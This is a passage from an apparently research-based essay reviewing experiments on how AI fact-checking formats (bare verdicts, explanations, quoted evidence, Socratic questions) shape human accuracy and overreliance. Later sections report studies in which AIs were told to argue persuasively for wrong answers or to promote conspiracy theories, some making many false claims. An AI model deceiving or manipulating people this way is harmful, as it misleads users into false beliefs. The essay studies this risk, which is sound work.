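This machinery was necessary because ordinary models are poor at questioning people. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o, given only a simple instruction, act as a tutor and debate a simulated student who believed the fallacy. It held its position in only 8.7% of the conversations, while LFTutor, which also ran on GPT-4o, did so in 87.9%. A user who argues an assistant out of a correct view may become more confident in the mistake.

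Twenty people then debated both tutors and rated LFTutor significantly better on eight of nine measures, including helpfulness (4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.35). But Shi and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became better at spotting fallacies. There is even less evidence for Favero and colleagues' chatbot, which they tested only on simulated students.

The choice of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

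People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance, so neither kind of question was clearly better than asking nothing. Yet participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, which suggests that assistants shouldn't choose their questions by user ratings alone.

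Questions may work better when people also have to explain their reasoning to someone else. *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason*, in American Science, reports that the tutor supported learning when students also had to explain their reasoning to classmates. The explaining may account for much of the benefit. Two friends in a dispute already have each other to explain things to, so an assistant could ask each of them to state the other's best argument.

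### Time, and users who leave

Asking questions takes longer than giving a verdict, as Danry acknowledges in an article by Conner-Simons for *MIT Technology Review*. The article describes the choice between telling and asking as a trade-off between speed and effort.

Asking questions first is most worth the extra time for kinds of claims that the user will meet often. If a conversation raises the user's chance of judging a similar claim correctly by *g*, and the user later meets *n* such claims, the conversation prevents *n* × *g* mistakes on average. If *g* is 5 percentage points, that is one mistake prevented for every 20 claims. Someone who spends a lot of time on social media may see 20 doubtful captions in a month, but few people will ever need to work out a wind turbine's energy payback again.

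The argument also requires *g* to be above zero once the assistant is gone, which can only be checked with a later test. Churina and colleagues used this kind of test, as did *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) and *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025). *Dialogues with AI* suggests that Socratic questions might build skill better than persuasion does.

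Users who want an answer may also go elsewhere. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, even if that effort would improve their decisions. The participants in these experiments earned money for staying, so the results can't show how many ordinary users would leave.

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people found the system more complex with forcing, but their wish to use it often fell only from 3.78 to 3.62 out of 5, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also cite research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, even though they learned more from active teaching. Users' dislike of questions is therefore weak evidence that the questions don't help, but it is still a good reason to ask only one or two.

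### Questions that contain their answers

A question can lead people as firmly as a statement. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which makes the area four times as large. Socrates insists that he only asks questions and teaches the boy nothing, but he supplies the key step himself by drawing a diagonal across the original square. The boy then agrees that a square built on that diagonal has the right area.

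In Socrates' defence, the boy can count the triangles and see that the answer is right. Users who check a photograph don't have everything they need in front of them, so they depend more on where the assistant tells them to look. If the assistant mistook a genuine photograph for a fake, it might ask whether the shadows look odd, and people who look for something odd often find it. Users might also defend the mistake more firmly than if they had accepted a verdict, because they would feel they had discovered it themselves.

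In a sample conversation published by Favero and colleagues, a simulated student goes along with two chatbot questions that imply opposite views. The chatbot asks whether we can even be sure that humans can produce new knowledge, and the student agrees that we can't. The chatbot then asks why the student believes that humans *can* produce it, and the student explains why. Real people are more stubborn, but the example suggests that we shouldn't judge a Socratic chatbot by how readily its students change their minds.

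One remedy is to ask only questions that would make sense whether the claim was true or false. "Where did this picture first appear?" passes this test, but "Does the quotation look complete to you?", from the earlier question-first answer about the windmill poster, doesn't really, because an assistant would hardly ask it unless something was missing. Questions that pass the test may be less effective, however. Danry and colleagues built their questions from what the AI knew about each statement, and the hints this gave may be part of the reason they worked.

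### Withholding a known answer

A user who asks whether a photograph is real may reasonably find the assistant evasive if it replies, "What do you think?" Delaying an answer about whether two cleaning products are safe to mix could be dangerous. Questions can also mislead people about the evidence, much as false balance does, because a user may assume that an assistant that won't answer doesn't know.

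An assistant can avoid misleading people by saying at the start that it has a view and will give it whenever the user asks. It might write, "I think the caption is wrong. Would you like to check it yourself first, or shall I explain?" This gives away the verdict, but the user can still work out the reasons. To get the user's independent judgment, the assistant could instead say only that it has an answer. Many users would probably ask for it immediately and then get little benefit from the questions.

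Defenders could reply that people who always skip the questions will never become good judges of evidence. But people also exercise their own judgment when they decide which questions deserve an evening's work. Someone who asks an assistant to settle an argument at dinner has not agreed to let it withhold the answer, as a student agrees to let a teacher do by signing up for a course.

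## Which answers help when the AI is right and protect when it is wrong

An AI assistant asked to settle an argument at dinner will sometimes be wrong, and probably nobody at the table will notice. Researchers show different people different parts of an AI's output to find out which ways of answering protect people from its wrong answers without losing the benefit of its correct ones.

Defenders of verdicts think people do best by following a better judge, so they expect the fullest answer to help most in such tests. Defenders of evidence expect people to do better with the evidence alone, because they think an explanation mostly makes the AI's mistakes more convincing.

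### Ten versions of one assistant

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test. Their fact-checking assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims and gives a verdict on each before judging the whole sentence. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed on the overall verdict.

They then divided online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. Everyone judged whether sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate and could search the web. One group had no help from the AI, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two complete analyses that reached opposite verdicts. The main results cover the 280 sentences from the earlier worked example on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Its verdicts on those sentences were right only 60.5% of the time.

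The table compares the main groups with the group that had no help. "Better" and "worse" mean the difference was statistically significant, and "no clear change" means it wasn't.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
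| Overall verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposed analyses | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

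A chart caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, but the higher figure doesn't fit the others. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the split figures in the top row of the table average 0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5%, or about 67.4%. The same weighting gives 73.3% for the evidence group. It also confirms the table's 45% accuracy when the AI was wrong, given the 69.8% overall and the 86% when the AI was right.

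Of the kinds of help, only quoted evidence clearly raised accuracy overall. It added eight points when the AI was right and did not lower accuracy when the AI was wrong. Reasoning with verdicts added almost 15 points when the AI was right but took away about 16 when it was wrong, so people were hardly more accurate overall than with no help. The loss occurred even though the screen warned people in several places that the information could be misleading. A bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work didn't prevent it either, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that higher stakes reduced overreliance in their maze experiments.

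Showing evidence may have done no harm when the AI was wrong because much of the evidence was sound. Jain and colleagues point out that they counted the AI as wrong whenever its overall verdict was wrong, even if it had found good pages and quoted them fairly. People who saw only the quotations could reach the right conclusion from material that the AI had misjudged. An assistant that missed the most important page would be a harder test of whether showing evidence protects people.

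The overall gain from evidence is also less certain than it appears in the table. Its *p*-value is 0.023, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. But nine groups had help, and with nine independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one such result almost a fifth of the time. The gain on sentences the AI got right has stronger support, with a *p*-value of 0.009. In the version with a bonus, people with evidence judged 72.4% of sentences correctly and people without help 68.9%, a gap that could be due to chance.

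### Passages or explanations

Si and colleagues compared passages with explanations more directly. They gave 80 people 20 claims each from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool one another. People judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 73% after reading ten Wikipedia passages, and 74% after reading ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with an explanation.

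These averages combine very different results for when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong. When it was right, people judged 87% of claims correctly with its explanation and 79% with the passages. When it was wrong, they judged 35% correctly with the explanation, 54% with the passages and 49% with no help. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, and had only 16 people in each group, but later experiments with newer models have found much the same pattern.

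People in another group, who saw both the passages and the explanation, were 87% accurate when ChatGPT was right, the same as with the explanation alone. When it was wrong, they were 43% accurate, compared with 35% for the explanation alone, but the groups are too small to distinguish these figures. So adding the passages did not clearly protect people, even though they took 2.7 minutes per claim and most said they had based their judgments on the passages. Warren and colleagues suggested that access to documents might prevent the overreliance that explanations cause, but this result gives little support to that idea.

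The same problem arises in the more routine task of extracting facts from documents. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another three passages chosen by matching keywords, and a third an explanation written by a language model. The overall differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance.

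| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

People with explanations accepted far too many answers, given that only 70% were right. The averages imply that they rejected only about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 74% for people with the full article and 81% for people with passages. But people with passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with only 2% for people with explanations. Three paragraphs often aren't enough to confirm a summary of a whole article, and in a later analysis people with the full article did best on answers that were lists or summaries. On simple facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy did not clearly differ.

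The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether or not it was correct. An AI that actually checked the answers would have caught more errors. Still, an assistant that explains its own wrong answer does much the same thing, because it argues for an answer it has already given.

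In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an invented assistant called Theta answered difficult factual questions and was right half the time. Each participant saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources. Every answer included a verdict, so none gave evidence alone.

| What Theta gave | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
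|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources improved people's accuracy whether Theta was right or wrong, while explanations helped only when it was right. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Poor sources would presumably have protected people less. People's accuracy was very low when Theta was wrong because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong anyway.

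### How often the AI must be right

In all four experiments, people did better with an explained verdict when the AI was right and better with passages or sources when it was wrong. As with Formats A and B earlier, the better choice overall depends on *p*, the share of claims on which the AI is right. Suppose that, compared with evidence, an explanation adds *G* points to people's accuracy when the AI is right and costs *C* points when it is wrong. Explanations then come out ahead when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

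*p* > *C* / (*C* + *G*)

| Experiment | Gain from explanations when AI right (*G*) | Cost when AI wrong (*C*) | Explanations better when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 7 points | 19 points | 74% |
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Kim and colleagues | 5 points | 15 points | 75% |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 74% |

The four thresholds are surprisingly close, given how much the tasks differed. Some of this similarity is probably luck, because each threshold has a wide margin of error and several of the figures behind them come from averages. The ratio between the columns is more informative. In each experiment, a wrong explanation did about two and a half to three times as much damage as a right one did good.

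Based on the rates from the DeepMind experiment, people using an assistant that is right 90% of the time would judge about 82% of claims correctly if it gave reasoning and a verdict, and about 78% if it gave evidence. Evidence did better on the difficult sentences DeepMind used, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. The calculation for the 90% assistant has the same limits as the deference threshold worked out earlier, and it leaves out the option of accepting every verdict. In the ChatGPT experiment, accepting every verdict would have produced 78% correct answers, more than people achieved with either passages or explanations.

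### Why a bare verdict can mislead less

When Theta was wrong, people judged 21.8% of the questions correctly when they saw only its answer and 17.2% when they also saw its explanation. This drop is small, but the drop was much larger in an experiment on people who started out right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked 420 psychology students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student got an AI's advice on five of them. The last was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. About half of the students saw a single line stating the "correct" answer. The others could talk for up to five minutes to GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer as persuasively as possible.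 The AI persuaded 17% of students with the single line and 42% with the conversation.

A bare verdict gives people no reasons to replace their own. A student who is sure of an answer can easily dismiss one unexplained sentence, but a fluent argument is harder to dismiss because it may contain a principle of physics that the student has never heard of and can't check. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who accepted ChatGPT's mistakes often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

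People also treat missing reasons as a warning. In all, 28 Theta users wrote that they went against its answer when it gave no explanation, and one said that single-sentence answers "felt incomplete". After a wrong bare answer, people said they would probably ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation. The experiment didn't let them ask, so it may understate how well a bare answer protects people who can keep talking to the assistant.

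DeepMind's results are similar. When the AI was wrong, people who also saw its confidence, or its evidence and reasoning, did significantly worse than people with no help, while people who saw only its overall verdict did not. This is weak evidence that showing only the verdict makes a difference, because a drop that falls just short of significance may still be real.

People can sometimes spot a wrong explanation because it contradicts itself. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions like this. People answered 30.3% of those questions correctly, compared with 16.7% when the wrong explanation was consistent. ChatGPT likewise rejected a claim that the judge Charles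 Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation was that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Among people who caught ChatGPT's mistakes from the explanation alone, contradictions were the most common reason. If better models contradict themselves less often, users will have this clue less often.

A bare verdict is still not a good safeguard, since people accepted 78% of Theta's wrong answers even when it gave no explanation. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of its right answers by 11 points and of its wrong answers by less than five. By the formula above, people would do better with the bare answer only if Theta were right less than about 30% of the time.

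Talking to the AI also gave students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues some useful information. On the earlier questions, among students who were never told the correct answers, the AI changed 81% of minds when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. The single-line messages changed 25% of minds when true and 32% when false, so they gave students no way to tell good advice from bad. But each student had an AI that was either always right or always wrong on these questions, so part of the gap between 81% and 48% might reflect the impression of the AI that students built up as they went along.

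That ability seems to depend on what people already know. In two similar experiments, Jones and colleagues ended with the question each student was least sure about. On that question, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. This is a problem for factual disputes, because people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know.

### Arguments for and against

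An assistant can also give the case for each side, which Si and colleagues call a contrastive explanation. When DeepMind showed people two opposed analyses, they could not simply adopt the AI's verdict. They did not overrely on the AI, but they also gained nothing when it was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the analyses because they were twice as long as the next longest format and the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides.

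ChatGPT's contrastive explanations, which argued both sides, had a similar effect. With them, people correctly judged 73% of claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right and 56% where it was wrong, compared with 87% and 35% when they read the ordinary explanation. Arguing both sides therefore removed much of the harm of wrong explanations and much of the benefit of right ones, leaving people about as accurate as they would have been with the passages.

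Reading both arguments doesn't always help, because a model can invent support for the wrong side. Given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, ChatGPT wrote one explanation supporting it and another refuting it by saying he was fifth. Without a source, a reader can do little more than judge which explanation sounds better, and people most often decided by comparing the strength of the two sides. In about 27% of cases, however, they noticed that both explanations gave the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for its assigned side. Readers would lose this clue if the model were better at arguing for any claim.

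Another version keeps the AI's answer on the screen and adds the points for and against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on high-school graduates, with 25 people in each group. The participants judged an AI's answers to eight problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Four of the answers were wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so they had to rely on what they saw on the screen.

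| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and the model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they saw reasons for and against than when they saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues write that no other format had both effects, but in their figures the summary of the working did too, by smaller margins. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

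The study's main measure is "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The study reports that reasons and full working increased false trust, but by this definition it was highest with the bare answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with reasons for the answer and 40.9% with reasons for and against. People accepted slightly more wrong answers with one-sided reasons than with the bare answer, but also many more right ones, so a smaller share of what they accepted was wrong. They also rated one-sided reasons helpful most often, 83% of the time, compared with 72% for reasons on both sides.

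This format may look better than two opposed analyses because it keeps the AI's answer on the screen. People see which side the AI supports, which is useful when it has more information than they do, and what might be wrong with its answer. Jain and colleagues note that in earlier research, debates between AIs helped human judges when the AIs had information the judges lacked, and did little otherwise. Their participants could search the web, so the AI had less of an advantage. Two friends with no time to search might get more from hearing both sides, but nobody in these experiments was in quite that position.

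### Fact-checks that are wrong or unsure

An assistant can mislead people without being definitely wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks written by people. ChatGPT did well on the false headlines, calling 18 of the 20 false and saying it was unsure about the other two. It was much less useful on the true headlines, where it called three true and four false, and said it was unsure about 13.

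ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Its correct verdicts on 18 false headlines had no clear effect on belief in them. Belief fell by almost 13 percentage points for the four true headlines it wrongly called false, and rose by about nine points for the two false headlines it was unsure about. These last two results are based on so few headlines that they may partly reflect the particular stories.

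Surprisingly, belief rose after an unsure answer. ChatGPT often wrote that a headline was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened, and some people may have taken "possible" as mild support. A stated probability might have been clearer. ChatGPT also had no search results, so an assistant that could look up the story would have been unsure less often.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because people became more likely to believe true headlines. This suggests that ChatGPT's main failure was that it could not confirm true headlines.

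In another version, participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. Those who looked were about 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks may not have caused the belief, since people may have been more inclined to look up headlines they already found plausible. Even so, DeVerna and colleagues' average results are a poor guide to the people who ask for a fact-check, who are the people an assistant serves.

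### Practice changes what helps

DeepMind got its best result from the combined system described earlier, in which people judge only the 280 low-confidence sentences. When those people had search results and evidence and decided by majority vote, the system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when they had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. With evidence, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, well above individuals' accuracy.

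The comparison isn't quite fair to the people without help. Their judgments came from the first round of the study, while the people with evidence took part in a later round that was open to everyone who had practised in the earlier ones. Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore be due to practice. The researchers also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they tested the system, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new sentences.

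In a further round, after practice, people's unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above what beginners had achieved with evidence. Evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the complete display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence brought a significant drop in accuracy, to 70.0%. The combined system was right 90.3% of the time when practised people worked alone and 90.5% when they had evidence, so nearly all of the benefit now came from their own skill.

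A persuasive explanation can do more harm to practised people because their own judgment is better. Evidence may have stopped helping them because they had learned to find it themselves, though the experiment didn't test this. They had spent hours checking sentences, unlike most people who ask an assistant about a fact. So the results for beginners probably apply better to ordinary users, while journalists and professional fact-checkers may be more like the practised group.

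### Learning when an assistant is wrong

Even without practice in checking claims, people who use an assistant that keeps making mistakes might learn to distrust it, which would protect them whatever form its answers took. Jones and colleagues found that people learn this distrust only if they find out that the answers were wrong.

In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with the AI and learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the AI had been right on the first four, 95% of the students accepted its answer to the fifth. When it had been wrong on all four, 61% still did. These were the questions the students had been least sure about. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same but never learned the correct answers, and they accepted the fifth answer about equally often after four right answers (90%) and four wrong ones (89%).

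The experiment with the 420 students confirmed this on questions they had answered correctly and confidently. Students who had learned the correct answers after each conversation accepted the final wrong answer 67% of the time if the AI had always been right before, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

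Like the students without feedback, most people who ask about a disputed fact don't find out whether the answer they got was right. Someone who asks which of two generals won a battle may never hear about it again, and a wrong answer will feel the same as a right one.

An AI's good record can also lead people to accept a false answer. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants took GPT-5's side after 83% of conversations and a human adviser's side after 65%. On the last question, they accepted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first experiment, when an AI that had been right four times in a row argued for a false answer, 23 of 24 students accepted it.

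## Whether evidence informs people or only persuades them

The AI that talked 23 of 24 students into a false answer did so by giving them reasons. A debater can use facts to win from either side, so evidence may not bring people closer to the truth in the way that defenders of showing it expect. An experiment that measures only how far people change their minds can't distinguish people who learned something from people who were only persuaded.

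### What facts add to a verdict

People who believe a conspiracy theory are a hard test for any correction, because just telling them it is false doesn't address their reasons for believing it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 2,193 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI then summed up the theory in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only participants who gave a rating of at least 50, and these participants' average was about 82. They rated the statement again after an exchange with an AI that argued against the theory.

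In the first experiment, the AI was GPT-4, and the researchers changed one feature of the exchange at a time.

| Version of the exchange | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
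| AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

The AI that could not use facts still said the theory was false. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and in 91% of its first messages it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. A verdict supported this way had about a third of the effect of the standard dialogue. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the standard dialogue.

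The second experiment used GPT-5.2. The standard dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message written for the participant's own theory lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4. A single message therefore produced most of the dialogue's effect, which matters for assistants because many users read one answer and leave.

People did more than defer to the AI. When Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with two earlier ones, they found a larger effect among people who trusted AI more. But even among people with little trust in AI, belief fell almost 11 points more than after an unrelated chat. Those who changed their minds mostly said the facts and logic had persuaded them.

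The experiments could easily have missed smaller differences. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only a gap of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so the length of the replies or the debate framing may matter somewhat. The version without facts also lacked sources and reasoned argument, so the result doesn't show whether people need the facts, the sources or the argument.

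Every participant also held a belief that the AI argued against, so an AI that made people doubt everything would have done well too.

The AI also stated facts in its own words, so participants received an explained verdict with many facts, not evidence in the sense used here. Even the AI instructed only to inform gave counterarguments, and no group saw sources alone. The experiments show that factual reasons add a great deal to a verdict, but not what an evidence-only answer would have achieved.

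### Labels and written corrections

Human fact-checkers have long had to choose between labeling a post false, which resembles giving a bare verdict, and writing a correction, which resembles giving an explained one. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of earlier research, concludes that labels can improve people's judgments of the posts that carry them, but that this depends on whether people trust whoever decides on the labels.

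In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) directly compared labels with explanations. They showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans. One group saw no fact-checks. For the others, each misleading post carried a label from experts, a label from ordinary users, or a real note from X's Community Notes explaining what was wrong.

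| Fact-check | Rise in how misleading people found the misleading posts | Trust in the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Label from experts | 7.1 points | 59 |
| Label from users | 6.0 points | 57 |
| Written note from users | 9.6 points | 63 |

Both columns use a scale from 0 to 100. People trusted a label from users slightly less than one from experts, so they probably trusted the notes more because of their content rather than their authors. The difference in trust between notes and expert labels was smallest when Trump supporters saw a note on a misleading post that suited their politics, but they still trusted the note a little more.

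Drolsbach and colleagues used only notes that users with differing views had rated helpful, so an average note might do less well. They also put fact-checks only on misleading posts. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a label or a note is wrong.

The expert label alone had about three-quarters of the effect of a note, while a verdict without facts had only about a third of the standard effect on conspiracy theories. This is likely because most people have no firm opinion about a post they have just seen, whereas believers in a theory have reasons that a label doesn't address. This fits the earlier meta-analyses that Costello and colleagues cite, including one by Walter and colleagues from 2020. In those, corrections had reliable but modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers.

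Adding an explanation to a label doesn't always help. *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023), an exploratory study of warnings on false headlines about COVID-19, found that people rated the headlines as most accurate with no warning, less accurate with a warning and an explanation, and less accurate still with a warning alone. The difference between the two kinds of warning only just reached statistical significance, but it is a reason not to assume that any explanation will strengthen a correct verdict.

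### When the verdict is wrong

Reasons can also make a wrong verdict more persuasive. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans to rate ten statements about health before and after feedback from a simulated AI fact-checking system. One group saw only the system's verdict of true or false. Another also saw poor reasons, such as vague ones or ones about cats when the statement was about humans. A third saw plausible reasons written by ChatGPT. The feedback was wrong for five of the ten statements.

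| What people saw | Moved towards the AI when it was wrong | Moved towards the AI when it was right | Correct majorities that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55% | 60% | 0 of 3 |
| Verdict and poor reasons | 59% | 61% | 1 of 3 |
| Verdict and plausible reasons | 72% | 66% | 3 of 3 |

Plausible reasons persuaded another 17% of people when the AI was wrong but only about another 6% when it was right. Each percentage is an average over five statements. Some of the difference may come from the statements themselves, because the AI was wrong about one set and right about another.

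The last column shows how an error can spread to most of the group. At first, most people were right about three of the five statements that the AI got wrong. When the AI gave only a verdict, it swayed many people, but most were still right about those three. When it gave plausible reasons, most people were wrong about all three. Five statements are too few for the exact count to mean much.

Poor reasons persuaded people about as well as no reasons. In the group that received poor reasons, 42% of people complained about the quality of the advice, yet on every statement at least 40% of the group moved towards the AI's verdict. Many people seem to have treated the verdict as information, even when they could see that the reasons for it were bad.

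A larger experiment on news headlines and trivia gives a rough estimate of how much harm comes from the verdict and how much from the reasons. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate 20 statements each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. The researchers estimate that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

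In both cases, the bare verdict accounts for about 70% of the harm. In the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, an expert label alone produced a similar share of a correct note's benefit. The two studies differ too much for the match to mean a lot, but together they suggest that reasons increase a verdict's effect by a similar proportion whether the verdict is right or wrong.

Danry and colleagues argue that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. A simpler interpretation is that people are already fairly good at telling true news from false. An honest verdict therefore often agrees with their initial rating, while a deceptive one usually contradicts it and so can change it more.

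Some people noticed when an explanation failed to support its verdict. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a bus tour for a campaign with a different name, which wouldn't make the headline true even if the tour were real. Deceptive explanations with gaps like this raised belief in false headlines less than those without them, but they didn't clearly lower belief in true headlines any less. People who said they knew a lot about a topic weren't protected either, and believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

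The researchers seem to have misclassified at least one fact. They list the trivia item "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and they label as deceptive an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. The estimates above come from the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

If factual reasons persuaded people only of the truth, it should be much harder for an AI to promote a conspiracy theory than to refute one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Participants chose a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

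| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

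The AI had permission to lie in every row except the third. On average, people moved about as far towards the theories as away from them. Lies don't seem to have been the main cause of the effect, because Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini and still raised belief the most.

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, behaved very differently when given the same instructions to promote the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. A model's training can therefore determine whether it persuades people to believe a theory or to doubt it, but users can't tell from one conversation how the model was trained.

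Requiring GPT-4o to use only true claims reduced the rise in belief by almost two-thirds, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. It often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The averages imply that belief rose by nearly eight points in the other 85%, so GPT-4o could still make a fairly persuasive case for theories that were mostly false while saying mostly true things.

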